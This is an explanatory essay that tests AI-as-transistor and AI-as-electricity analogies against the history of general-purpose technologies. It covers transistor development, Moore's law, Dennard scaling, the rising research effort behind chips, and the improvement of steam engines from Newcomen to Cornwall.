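# AI and earlier general-purpose technologies: what the transistor, steam and electricity say about breakthroughs and refinement

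## What is being claimed when AI is likened to the transistor?

People who forecast the course of artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to earlier technologies, usually the steam engine, electric power or the transistor, the small electronic switch that Bell Laboratories demonstrated in 1947. A modern computer chip contains billions of transistors. Each of these technologies began with a founding invention that was improved over decades, and the economy took a long time to absorb the result. If AI is a technology of this kind, their history may help predict how fast AI will improve and how soon it will affect the wider economy. These are separate questions, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one to answer the other.

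The best-known recent version of the comparison comes from *Three Observations*, a February 2025 essay by Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Altman suggested that AI's economic role may in some ways come to resemble that of the transistor, which began as a major advance in science, scaled up well and found its way into nearly every industry. He added that hardly anyone thinks about transistors or the companies that make them, yet everyone expects computers, cars and toys to perform miracles, and that the gains reach nearly everybody.

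By July he had mostly dropped the hedges. At a conference on bank capital, Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, asked him for a historical analogy. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he calls the transistor the analogy he likes most. He described it as a piece of deep physics that was very hard to discover and easy to understand afterwards. A boom in semiconductor companies followed, and most of those companies have since receded into the background. He pointed out that nobody in the room thought of the microphone as a transistor device, and he expected that people would soon stop talking about "AI companies" too.

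More recently he has preferred electricity. In September 2026 he told technology and trade ministers of the G20 countries that refusing AI would be about as bad an idea as refusing electricity a century ago. In the transcript in Grabien's *A Country Rejecting Artificial Intelligence Would Be Similar to Rejecting Electricity*, he admits that he is biased and "trying to talk my book", a trader's phrase for promoting what one already owns. In response, The Citizen's column *Is artificial intelligence (AI) now the new electricity?* accepts the comparison and points out that electricity comes with circuit breakers, qualified electricians and compliance certificates for houses. Read that way, the comparison supports strict regulation, which was not the mood of the meeting. Electricity has many properties, so a comparison with it will support almost any conclusion until somebody specifies which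 property is meant.

### Three claims in one comparison

The comparison between AI and the transistor contains three claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

One concerns the path of the technology: a single founding discovery, then a long run of steady improvement. At the Federal Reserve, Altman set two regularities side by side. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. AI has its "scaling laws", which relate the performance of a model to the resources that go into it. *Three Observations* puts the relation roughly as

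intelligence ≈ *k* × log(resources),

where the resources are chiefly data and computing power, and *k* is a constant. With logarithms to base ten, multiplying the resources by ten adds *k* to the model's intelligence. Adding another *k* takes another factor of ten, or a hundred times the original outlay. So the two regularities differ in kind. Moore's law has a calendar in it and the scaling law does not: it relates performance to inputs, and it yields steady progress from year to year only if the effective inputs keep multiplying. Altman thinks they will, because he holds that each equal step in intelligence is worth far more than the one before and that investors will therefore go on paying. That is a conjecture about economics, and nothing in the scaling law guarantees it.

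Testing the claim of steady improvement requires a long series of performance measurements, marked with the dates of the major inventions and set beside the growth of spending. We could then ask whether performance would have levelled off without the later inventions. The series also needs a starting point. The transistor has a date, but Altman has not named AI's counterpart to it. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he credits "scientific insights" for models such as GPT-4 and o3, and says these insights were hard-won and will carry the field very far. A long run of improvement that follows several insights differs somewhat from one that follows a single discovery. He also told the Federal Reserve's audience that AI may at some point invent its own next versions, and the transistor is at best a partial guide to that prospect.

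Another claim is that the technology spreads into every industry. The best evidence for this is the share of firms, households or machines that relied on the technology each year. Total consumption is a poor substitute because a few heavy users can account for much of it. According to Infobae's *Altman dijo que usar la IA “no es negociable”* (2026), Altman, quoting from memory, told the G20 ministers that the average person on the planet had gone from zero to about 100,000 tokens a month in six and a half years. A token is the unit of text that a language model processes. He also said that the largest user he knew of consumed hundreds of billions of tokens a month. At 200 billion, that user would consume as much as two million average people, so the average can climb steeply while most industries do very little with AI. Even an accurate count of users doesn't show whether they benefit. A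 factory may install a machine years before its owners work out how to profit from it, so adoption and productivity need to be measured separately.

The remaining claim is that most of the gains go to users rather than makers. The relevant evidence is how closely prices follow the cost of supply as it falls, and how makers' profits compare with what their customers save or become newly able to do. Altman gave the ministers a good example from the history of lighting. An hour of light once took five hours of work to pay for, and today nobody knows what it costs. People who read after dark have benefited greatly, whatever the makers of lamps and power stations have earned.

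Altman's remarks about his own company fit this claim less comfortably. At an infrastructure summit held by the investment firm BlackRock in March 2026, he foresaw intelligence as a utility, like electricity or water, that people would buy from his company on a meter, according to IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell*. The two positions can be consistent, since electricity customers also pay for what they use and still keep most of the benefit so long as the price stays near the cost. But a market of many chip firms that fade from view is different from one in which a single supplier has a meter in every building, and the history of the transistor does not show which of them AI will have. Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* reports that he also warned at the event that if there is too little computing capacity, the price rises and AI "kind of goes to rich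 people". His remedy is to flood the market. Low prices for consumers would still not ensure a fair division between workers and owners, and *Three Observations* acknowledges that technology does not bring equality by itself and that the balance between capital and labour may need early intervention.

### General-purpose technologies

Steam, electricity and the transistor are supposed to be examples of what economists call general-purpose technologies. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries using it. The definition comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992), in *General Purpose Technologies*, a working paper published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995. They were dissatisfied with growth models that did not distinguish the microprocessor from any other new electronic gadget, and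 they proposed these three criteria for doing so.

Pervasiveness means that many industries use the technology as an input because it performs a generic function they all need. That function was continuous rotary motion for the steam engine and later the electric motor. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the installed horsepower in American manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century and more than 80% by 1930.

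Technological dynamism means the function keeps getting cheaper or better. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's example is computer memory, where a kilobit cost over four dollars in the early 1970s and less than one cent about two decades later. Each fall in price also brings in users for whom the technology had been too expensive.

Their last criterion is innovational complementarities. An advance in the general-purpose technology makes innovation more profitable for its users, and their innovations in turn make further advances worth pursuing. When banks bought mainframe computers, for instance, they had to write their own software for processing transactions and change their procedures to suit it, which they would have had no reason to do without the computer.

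Two of the three claims in Altman's comparison, improvement and spread, are part of the definition of a general-purpose technology. The third, about who ends up with the gains, is not, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model complicates it. In their model, neither makers nor users capture the full value of what they invent, because some of it always goes to the other side. If the two deal only through ordinary arm's-length sales, both invest less than would be best for everyone, and innovation comes "too little, too late". Large gains for users can therefore weaken the incentive to keep improving the technology.

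Economic historians have complained that the category of general-purpose technologies is loose and that its members are chosen in hindsight. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's own footnotes illustrate the looseness. They remark there that a 1957 account of hybrid corn corresponds closely to their notion, at least within agriculture. Breeders had found a method for producing superior corn for one locality after another, which was dynamic and fertile, but a category that includes both this method and the steam engine would benefit from a cut-off point. The criteria have not settled disputes over the central cases either. The economists Jovanovic and Rousseau compared the era of electricity with that of information technology and found the two similar, but they report that Robert Gordon, comparing the same pair in 2000, thought information technology fell short.

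The more damaging criticism for forecasting is that people identify general-purpose technologies in hindsight. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg admit that it would have been hard to predict that rotary motion would be used for sewing and polishing, or computing for mixing fuel and air in car engines. If observers recognise these technologies only after they have transformed the economy, the claim that such technologies transform economies is circular. The list also leaves out technologies that looked universal and then stalled.

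Defenders of the concept reply that the criteria describe the technology and its users, not how much growth must eventually follow. While a technology is young, one can check whether it performs a generic function, whether its price is falling, and whether its users are inventing things around it. The theory also predicts that research in the user industries becomes more productive when the core technology improves, which could turn out to be false. I see no reason in the criticism to doubt that this partly answers the charge of circularity.

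The checklist for general-purpose technologies still leaves room for argument because it sets no threshold for qualifying. The step from a single technology to the growth of a whole economy also remains an inference. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg acknowledge that their model covers only the technology and its users, and that they draw the implications for aggregate growth by induction.

AI meets the criteria to different degrees. Dynamism is the easiest to grant, even if one discounts Altman's claim that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. On pervasiveness, Cook (2025), in *AI - a Fed policymaker's view*, described AI as "permeating every corner of the economy", but this was a central banker's opening remark in a speech, not a measurement. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, judged that AI's practical application was at an early stage and that it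 had so far added only modestly to productivity. Both could be right if many firms were trying AI but few had yet reorganised around it. Kishtainy nonetheless thinks AI is probably a general-purpose technology and also a new method of invention, which bears on complementarities. Altman's support for that criterion is anecdotal. Scientists tell OpenAI that they are two or three times as productive, and he guesses that Codex, the company's programming tool, does in about 17 minutes what once took a start-up three months.

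### Breakthroughs, refinements and the level of description

The claim that a technology improves steadily after a founding discovery depends on a distinction between breakthroughs and refinement. A breakthrough is an invention that makes a new line of improvement possible. Refinement is everything that later improves the technology along that line, from small adjustments to substantial inventions. A refinement may take years of work and a good deal of genius.

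Improvement in one technical approach often follows an S-curve. It is slow while engineers learn what works, then fast, then slow again as the approach nears some limit. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expect every general-purpose technology to run into steep diminishing returns eventually, until a scientific breakthrough opens a new course. Several S-curves, each taking over as the last one flattens, can look like a single smooth line, so a smooth record of improvement could come from one breakthrough or a dozen.

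The number of breakthroughs one counts also depends on how closely one looks. The planar process of 1959, for example, formed transistors in the flat surface of a silicon wafer beneath a protective layer of oxide. A historian of the transistor could correctly call this a refinement, and a historian of manufacturing could correctly call it a breakthrough. The transistor had existed for more than a decade, and its function stayed the same. But firms could now make many transistors together and connect them on one piece of silicon, which began the line of improvement that Moore's law describes.

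The same difficulty arises with the transformer, the neural-network design that researchers published in 2017 and that underlies today's large language models. (A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numbers.) Someone who dates the field from the first neural networks will call the transformer a refinement, while someone who starts with language models will call it the founding invention. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is an input that a developer can buy more of without inventing anything, so it is neither a breakthrough nor a refinement. Any account of AI's progress therefore has to separate the gains that came from new ideas from those that came from buying more compute.

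## How did the transistor of 1947 become the modern chip?

On 16 December 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, physicists at Bell Laboratories, made the first transistor by getting a small slab of germanium to amplify an electrical signal. Modern chips instead use a transistor that works on a different principle, and nobody had a working one until 1959. Engineers spent the next half-century shrinking it. Building chips with billions of parts also took further inventions and a growing research effort.

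### From gold contacts to silicon

Bell Labs wanted to replace the vacuum tube, which could amplify a weak signal or switch a current but was fragile and used a lot of power. In April 1945 William Shockley, who was organising the laboratory's research on solids, designed a substitute made from a semiconductor, a material such as germanium or silicon whose conductivity can vary widely. He meant to control the conductivity with an external electric field. Others had filed patents on this "field effect" since the 1920s without producing an amplifier, and Shockley's design also failed. A year later, according to the Computer History Museum's *1947*, John Bardeen suggested that electrons at the surface of the semiconductor were keeping the field out.

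He and Brattain made their amplifier another way. They pressed two gold contacts, very close together, against the germanium and found that the voltage on one controlled the current through the other, with a gain of up to 100. Even the inventors probably did not understand some details of how this "point-contact" transistor worked, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How the First Transistor Worked*. Manufacturers later improved it by passing a large current through one of the contacts, but the treatment was unreliable, and they threw away the transistors that did not survive it. Point-contact transistors still stayed in production until 1966, partly because they were fast.

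The weakness of the 1947 transistor was its point contacts. IEEE Spectrum's *The Irresistible Transistor* recounts that Raytheon put a point-contact transistor into production for hearing aids in 1948, but it was too unstable to replace the tube. By the end of January 1948, Shockley, furious that the patent application left out his name, had designed a sturdier device called the junction transistor. It had no point contacts, and its working parts were three layers inside the crystal. Impurities give each layer either spare electrons (n-type) or missing ones (p-type), and a small current into the thin middle layer controls a much larger current through all three. Bell Labs did not announce a working version until July 1951.

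Hearing aids then switched quickly to transistors. The first transistorised model went on sale in 1952 at $229.50, with one transistor and two tubes, and by 1954, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*, 97% of hearing aids used transistors alone. Hearing aid buyers would pay heavily for small size and long battery life, and so would some radio buyers. The Regency TR-1 radio of October 1954 contained four transistors, cost $49.95 and sold more than 100,000 units. In most other equipment, tubes remained cheaper. Transistors were expensive partly because most early ones did not work. Carl David Todd, an engineer at General Electric, recalled in the Semiconductor Museum's *Early Transistor History at GE* that the company's overall yield, the share of its output it could sell, was at first about 1%. Raytheon relabelled transistors too poor for hearing aids and sold them to hobbyists.

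Germanium itself was the next obstacle. A germanium transistor leaks more current as it warms up and stops working above about 75 °C, which made it useless to the armed forces and a problem for the telephone system. Silicon holds its electrons more tightly and tolerates heat, but it melts at 1415 °C and, once molten, reacts with almost any crucible. IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor* reports that Morris Tanenbaum made a silicon transistor at Bell Labs in January 1954 and the laboratory kept quiet about it. Texas Instruments made its own in April from silicon that cost $500 a pound. In May its research director, Gordon Teal, took some of the transistors to a conference in Ohio, along with a record player. The music stopped when he dipped the player's germanium transistor in hot oil, but kept playing when he did the same with a silicon one.

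Two laboratories had reached the same device within three months because both could now grow crystals well enough and DuPont had begun to supply pure enough silicon. The 1947 transistor was also invented independently elsewhere. Herbert Mataré and Heinrich Welker, two German physicists working near Paris, built a nearly identical point-contact transistor in June 1948, before they had heard of Bell's. The transistor was hard to discover, as Altman says, but the field was ready for it, and it seems that someone else would soon have discovered it if Bell had not.

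### Learning to print

Early makers formed a transistor's layers by changing the impurities in the molten material or how fast they pulled the crystal from it. Both methods were hard to control. Calvin Fuller at Bell Labs instead exposed a finished crystal to hot gas containing the impurity, whose atoms diffused into the surface. Diffusion produced layers only micrometres thick, which made transistors faster, and it worked on the whole face of a silicon wafer at once.

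Eight scientists and engineers who had quit Shockley's company founded Fairchild Semiconductor in September 1957 to turn this into a product. They combined diffusion with photolithography. In photolithography, a worker coats an oxidised wafer with light-sensitive resin, shines light through a patterned mask, and uses acid to cut the pattern into the oxide. Impurities then diffuse into the silicon only through the openings. Gordon Moore, one of the eight and later a co-founder of Intel, recalls in *The Role of Fairchild in Silicon Technology* (1998) how improvised the work was. Two of his colleagues made the first masks with movie-camera lenses, after searching a San Francisco shop for the three that matched best. The finest features measured about 125 micrometres, slightly more than the thickness of a sheet of paper. Fairchild shipped its first hundred transistors to IBM in 1958, at $150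 each, for the onboard computer of a bomber.

Then Fairchild's transistors started to fail. They were shaped like a mesa, a flat-topped hill, and the boundaries between their layers were exposed on the sides. A speck of solder inside the sealed can was enough to ruin one, and for a time Fairchild tested its stock by tapping each can with a pencil. In December 1957, before the company had sold anything, the physicist Jean Hoerni had written down a remedy, which was to leave the oxide on the wafer after diffusion so that it covered the boundaries. His colleagues ignored it because engineers generally believed that the used oxide was dirty and had to come off, and because the design needed four masks when Fairchild's camera could make only three. The company tried the idea only when the failures threatened its sole product.

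IEEE Spectrum's *The Silicon Dioxide Solution* reports that this method, called the planar process, at first yielded a few working transistors in every hundred, far fewer than the mesa process. Fairchild raised the yield by tracking down dust and pinholes, and sold its first planar transistor in April 1960. Planar transistors leaked as little as 1% as much current as mesa transistors, and the contractor building the guidance system for the Minuteman nuclear missile insisted on them.

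Reliable transistors still had to be connected, and a circuit with thousands of parts had thousands of hand-made connections, any of which could fail. In 1958 Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments made all the components of a circuit in one piece of semiconductor, but he still connected them with loose wires. In January 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild saw that Hoerni's oxide was an excellent insulator and that aluminium strips printed on top of it could serve as the wiring. The components also had to be insulated from each other within the silicon. Fairchild first did this by diffusing boron into both faces of a very thin wafer for 24 hours, until the boron met in the middle.

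The resulting integrated circuits went on sale in March 1961. Moore concedes that they were expensive and performed no better than ordinary circuits. They did save space and weight, which military contractors would pay for, and the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer was the first production computer to commit to using them, according to the Computer History Museum (2017). Texas Instruments brought its own chips to market more than six months after Fairchild, and only after licensing the planar process. Hoerni had developed that process to keep dirt out of a transistor, but it turned out to matter far more for the wiring.

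### The transistor that scaled

Those first chips contained junction transistors. In 1959, John Atalla and Dawon Kahng at Bell Labs made a working field-effect transistor, which Shockley had tried and failed to do in 1945. Atalla had been studying layers of oxide grown on hot silicon, and the Computer History Museum's *1960* credits their success to the finding that such a layer greatly reduces surface states, the trapped electrons that Bardeen had blamed for keeping the electric field out of the silicon. The device is called a MOSFET, for metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor. A metal plate, the gate, sits on a thin film of oxide above the silicon between two terminals. A voltage on the gate draws charge to the surface below and opens a conducting channel between the terminals. The channel closes when the voltage is removed.

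MOSFETs were generally slower than junction transistors, and their behaviour drifted. Moore's team found them easy to make but almost impossible to keep stable, until it noticed that those with molybdenum gates drifted much less than those with aluminium gates. The drift came from traces of sodium given off by the hot tungsten filament that the team used to evaporate the aluminium. It applied the molybdenum by a cleaner method. In 1963 Frank Wanlass, also at Fairchild, showed how to pair two complementary kinds of MOSFET so that a circuit draws significant power only when it switches. Nearly all processors and memories now use this arrangement, known as CMOS. According to the Computer History Museum's *Tortoise of Transistors Wins the Race*, the MOSFET displaced the junction transistor from integrated circuits only in the late 1970s.

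The MOS transistor was simple, used little power in CMOS form, and improved as it got smaller. Laws (2018), in *13 Sextillion & Counting*, describes it as the most frequently manufactured human artifact in history. He cites an estimate that 2.9 sextillion (2.9 × 10²¹) had been made by 2014. If the 13 sextillion in his title is about right for 2018, more than three-quarters of all transistors made by then had been made since 2014.

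This history complicates the story of one discovery followed by steady improvement. The MOSFET does the same job as the device of 1947, but it relies on the physical principle behind the failed attempt of 1945. The work of 1947 contributed mainly knowledge, especially Bardeen's explanation of that failure, and an industry that knew how to purify semiconductors, diffuse impurities into them and print circuit patterns on them. A forecaster at Bell Labs in 1948 who predicted a great future for the transistor would have been right, but would have had little reason to expect it to come from the approach that had failed in 1945.

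### Moore's forecast

Moore made his famous prediction while chips still used junction transistors. His argument, in Moore (1965), in *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, is about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon and the package over more of them. It also raises the chance that a defect spoils the whole chip. At any time, therefore, some number of components gives the lowest cost for each one, and in 1965 that number was about 50. It had been doubling roughly every year. Moore saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years, which would bring it to 65,000 in 1975. (Ten doublings multiply by 1,024, so he was in effect starting from 64.)

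Moore drew his line through only five points, covering 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. His forecast still did very well. He predicted ten doublings in ten years, a thousandfold rise, and the industry managed nine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, so he was too high by a factor of about two.

In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the growth in components per chip since 1959, about 65,000-fold, into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made room for about 32 times as many components in the same area. Together these account for a factor of 640, which leaves about 100 for what he called "device and circuit cleverness", mostly ways of wasting less of the surface. Better design therefore contributed the most, between six and seven of the sixteen doublings, compared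 with five from finer lines and a little over four from larger chips.

Moore thought that chips could continue to get larger and the lines on them finer. But components were already packed nearly as tightly as they could be, so he expected better design to increase their number by only another factor of four. He therefore predicted that by the end of the decade the number of components on a chip would double about every two years instead of every year, which became the usual form of Moore's law. He predicted this slowdown by considering which parts of the trend could continue, and would have missed it if he had simply extended the earlier trend.

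Finer lines depended on lithography. Lines were 25 micrometres wide in the first integrated circuits and 5 micrometres wide in those of 1975. Light cannot easily print details much smaller than its own wavelength, so over the following decades manufacturers moved from visible light to ultraviolet, and then to lasers with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). They made several more generations of chips with those lasers by putting water between the lens and the wafer and by printing one pattern in several passes. Since 2019 the most advanced chips have relied on extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass both absorb it, so the machines work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses.

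How well has the two-year rule held? The usual starting point is Intel's 4004 of 1971, the first microprocessor on general sale, with about 2,300 transistors. At the other end stands Blackwell, the AI processor that Nvidia announced in 2024, to which NVIDIA attributes 208 billion. Then

208,000,000,000 ÷ 2,300 ≈ 90 million ≈ 2^26.4,

or some 26 doublings in 53 years, almost exactly one every two years.

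The count for the 4004 is a round number, but an error of 10% would shift the result by only about a seventh of a doubling. Blackwell consists of two separate pieces of silicon, or dies, each with 104 billion transistors according to The Next Platform. Moore counted transistors per die, and by that measure the number has doubled 25.4 times, or once every 25 months. Some of that growth came from larger dies. The 4004 measured about 3 by 4 millimetres, while each Blackwell die is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, about 26 by 33 millimetres. The increase in area accounts for about six of the doublings, which leaves about 19 for density, or one every two and three-quarter years. Moore's law therefore fits the number of transistors in the whole product almost perfectly, but it fits their density noticeably less well.

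### Why smaller used to mean faster

For about three decades, shrinking a transistor also made it faster without producing more heat per unit area. Moore wrote in 1965 that smaller dimensions allow "higher speed for the same power per unit area". Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the scaling rule in 1974.

Suppose engineers divide every length in a MOSFET, including the thickness of the oxide, by a factor *k*, and divide the voltage by *k* too. The electric field, which is voltage over distance, stays the same, so the device behaves as before. Each transistor occupies 1/*k*² of the area, so *k*² times as many fit on the chip. The gate's capacitance, the charge it needs per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the oxide's thickness, so it falls to (1/*k*²) ÷ (1/*k*) = 1/*k* of its original value. The current also falls to 1/*k*.

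The time a transistor takes to switch is proportional to capacitance × voltage ÷ current, which gives

(1/*k*) × (1/*k*) ÷ (1/*k*) = 1/*k*.

It can therefore switch *k* times as often. The power it uses is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × switching rate:

(1/*k*) × (1/*k*²) × *k* = 1/*k*².

When a transistor's dimensions and voltage are all divided by *k*, *k*² times as many transistors fit in the same area and each uses 1/*k*² of the power, so the power per unit of area does not change. With *k* at 1.4, a typical step between generations, a manufacturer got twice as many transistors running 40% faster on a chip that was no hotter.

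The rule broke down around 2005 because the supply voltage could not keep falling. A MOSFET turns on at a threshold voltage, which must fall with the supply voltage if the device is to stay fast. But a transistor still leaks current below its threshold, and the leakage grows at least tenfold for every 0.1 volt or so that engineers lower the threshold. That rate depends on temperature, not on the size of the device. Once a chip has hundreds of millions of transistors, leakage accounts for a large part of the power it uses. The oxide had meanwhile shrunk to about five atoms thick, and electrons were passing through it. Supply voltages, which had fallen from five volts, stopped at around one volt.

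| Effect of dividing lengths by *k* | Voltage falls too | Voltage fixed, faster switching | Voltage fixed, same switching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | *k*² | *k*² | *k*² |
| Switching rate | *k* | *k* | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 1/*k*² | 1 | 1/*k* |
| Power per area | 1 | *k*² | *k* |

With the voltage fixed, continuing to raise the speed would have doubled the heat from each square millimetre in every generation. Even at constant speed, chips got hotter. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion cycles a second in 2004, and the company then cancelled a planned 4-billion version. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 billion in short bursts, an improvement that had once taken two or three years.

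### After 2005

Transistors were still getting smaller, so manufacturers could fit more of them on a chip and needed another use for them. In 2005 Intel and AMD began selling desktop processors with two cores, each in effect a complete processor. Extra cores help only with work that a programmer can divide. If a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make it more than ten times faster. Programmers therefore took over part of the work of improving performance from chipmakers.

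To reduce leakage, engineers changed the transistor's materials and then its shape. In 2007 Intel began to replace the silicon oxide under the gate, which had made both the planar process and the MOSFET possible, with a compound of hafnium. The compound has the same electrical effect in a thicker layer, which fewer electrons cross. In a flat transistor the gate controls the channel only from above, and when the channel is very short, current leaks underneath. The FinFET, which Intel brought to market in 2012, makes the channel an upright fin with the gate wrapped around three sides. In gate-all-around transistors, the channel is a stack of thin sheets, each surrounded by the gate. Samsung started making them in 2022, and TSMC and Intel were also producing them by early 2026. The names of these manufacturing generations, such as "2 nanometre", no longer correspond to any length on the chip.

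Blackwell uses the older FinFET and shows other ways of making progress. According to The Next Platform, Nvidia was unable to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process and settled for a refined version of the process used for its previous processor, Hopper. Hopper had 80 billion transistors, and each Blackwell die has only 30% more. The rest of the increase came from joining two dies with a connection that carries 10 terabytes a second, which gets around the limit that, according to All About Circuits, optics set on the size of a single die. This is progress for buyers, but it takes twice as much silicon.

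The remaining gains come from specialisation. A general-purpose processor uses many of its transistors to control which instructions run next, while an AI processor uses far more of them to multiply large tables of numbers. In a technical account of the later Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA claims 15 quadrillion operations a second on four-bit numbers, whereas scientific computing normally uses 64-bit numbers. Much of the improvement in AI chips has come from discovering how little precision the work requires, so a chart that compares this figure with those of older machines is comparing calculations done at different levels of precision.

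### The price of a steady line

Transistor counts rose steadily, but the effort behind them did not stay constant. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They treat growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

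Doubling every two years amounts to a continuous growth rate of about 35% a year. If the number of researchers rises 18-fold while that rate stays the same, each researcher contributes one eighteenth as much to it. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) divided the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers from 1971 to 2014 by the pay of highly educated workers to find how many researchers the money could hire. The result corresponds to a fall in research productivity of 6.8% a year, which means each doubling took roughly 14% more researchers than the one before.

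The size of the increase depends on which research is counted. Chip companies also spend money on things other than fitting more transistors on a chip, and Bloom and colleagues tried several ways to exclude that spending. Their narrowest measure gives an eightfold rise and their broadest a 26-fold rise. For Intel alone the increase is 347-fold, mostly because Intel was tiny in 1971. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge the risk that missing records from early firms exaggerate the increase. All of these measures show a substantial rise in research effort.

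A reply in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions whether the growing number of researchers needs explaining. It argues that chips are now millions of times denser than in the early 1970s, so another doubling is a vastly larger achievement and it would be odd if it took no more people. By the two-year rule, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, and the last added a million times as many transistors to each chip as the first. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity rose more than 50,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues, who measure ideas as percentage improvements, partly concede the point. They say a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

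Chip firms kept pace with Moore's law by multiplying their inputs. They could do so because each generation of chips sold well enough to pay for the next.

The industry may have kept pace with Moore's law partly because it was aiming to. Intel's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* presents the law as the principle that guided chip development from 1965 onwards, and it is called a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in the abstract to a 2006 reprint of Moore's article. A shared target would help because a new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, resins, wafers and testing equipment at the same time, all from different companies. A supplier that is ready two years early has nobody to sell to. From the early 1990s the American industry published a joint roadmap with dates for each advance, which became international later in the decade and continued until 2016. Companies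 that expected their rivals to double the number of components on a chip on schedule also had good reason to do the same.

The dates do not support the strong version of this view, however. Moore's five data points date from before he drew his line, so nobody could have been aiming at it. The two-year pace was established by the 1970s, well before the first roadmap, which made no obvious difference to the trend. The industry has also missed targets it badly wanted to hit. Doubling every year gave way to doubling every two years when the scope for tighter packing ran out, and clock speeds stalled when voltages stopped falling. Intel had more invested in Moore's law than anyone, yet its 10-nanometre process came about three years late.

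A weaker version of the claim fits the record better. Physics allowed transistors to shrink unusually far, and for decades smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster, which brought in the money to keep shrinking them. Costs have also fallen steadily with accumulated production in many industries that had no roadmap. Within the limits set by physics, a shared expectation helped hundreds of chip firms coordinate their timing and probably made progress steadier than it would otherwise have been.

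## Did steam engines and electric power improve in the same way?

Steam engines and power stations improved in much the same way as the chip, but far more slowly. In each case, the first version was crude, decades of improvement followed, and the form people now remember came later and often worked on a different principle. The best steam engines took about 30 years to double in efficiency and the best power stations about 20, while the number of transistors in a leading chip doubled every two years.

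### From Newcomen to Cornwall

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam pumping engine in 1712, to drain mines. It had a large beam that rocked on a central pivot, with pump rods hanging from one end and a piston from the other. The weight of the rods pulled the piston up while steam filled the cylinder below it. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam and left a partial vacuum, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down, raising the water. The steam didn't have to push the piston, so it could stay at atmospheric pressure, which the boilers of the time could safely hold. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, describes the engine as robust, simple and almost free of maintenance costs.

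The Newcomen engine also burned a lot of coal. The cold water that condensed the steam also chilled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam lost much of its heat rewarming the metal. This mattered less at coal mines, where fuel was cheap. The copper and tin mines of Cornwall had to bring coal by sea from Wales, and few could afford to run one.

Engineers compared steam engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise by one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. John Smeaton built a small model engine and varied its parts one at a time to find the best proportions. In 1772, sixty years after Newcomen's first engine, he completed a full-sized engine that worked the same way as Newcomen's but had a duty of 9.45 million, almost twice that of earlier engines.

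James Watt changed how the steam engine worked. In his 1769 patent, he added a separate condenser, a second vessel connected to the cylinder by a pipe. The cylinder could stay hot while the condenser stayed cold, so the engine no longer had to reheat the cylinder at every stroke. Watt's first pumping engines had a duty of 18 million foot-pounds per bushel of coal, and his later ones reached 26 million.

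*A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* (Pole, 1844) lists several other changes from the same period. Steam replaced the atmosphere as the force on the piston, and the double-acting engine used steam to push in both directions. The most important change for fuel use was expansion, in which a valve cuts off the steam partway through the stroke. The steam already in the cylinder keeps pushing as it expands, so the engine gets work from it that would otherwise be wasted.

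Expansion saves little when the steam starts near atmospheric pressure, because its pressure soon falls too low to be useful. High-pressure steam can expand several times over before that happens. But a large expansion in one cylinder makes the piston's push uneven and repeatedly heats and cools the metal, so in his compound engine of 1781 the Cornish engineer Jonathan Hornblower had the steam expand first in a small cylinder and then in a larger one. Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, obstructed Hornblower's work by refusing to license their patent, which Parliament had extended to 1800. They charged the mines a third of what a Watt engine saved on coal, and Nuvolari thinks their patent did much to slow the steam engine's improvement.

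In 1812 another Cornishman, Richard Trevithick, combined Watt's condenser with high-pressure steam and expansion in what became known as the Cornish engine. He did not patent it. The best Cornish engines had a duty of 47 million around 1821 and more than 100 million by the time Pole wrote, while the average rose from 28 million to over 50 million. Pole found it hard to say who was responsible for the improvement. Engineers had raised the pressure, cut the steam off earlier, enlarged the boilers, improved the pumps and insulated the hot parts, all so gradually that he could not date each change.

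Duty converts easily into efficiency. If a pound of coal contains 12,000 British thermal units (Btu) of heat, and each Btu is equivalent to 778 foot-pounds of work, a bushel contains

84 × 12,000 × 778 ≈ 784 million foot-pounds.

The early Newcomen engines turned about 0.6% of the coal's energy into raised water, Watt's later engines about 3%, and the best Cornish engines about 13%, or perhaps 11% if they burned richer coal. Duty, the work done per unit of coal, rose about 20-fold in 130 years, or a little over four doublings. Smeaton contributed almost one doubling, the separate condenser almost another, later work on Watt's engine half of one, and the Cornish engineers nearly two.

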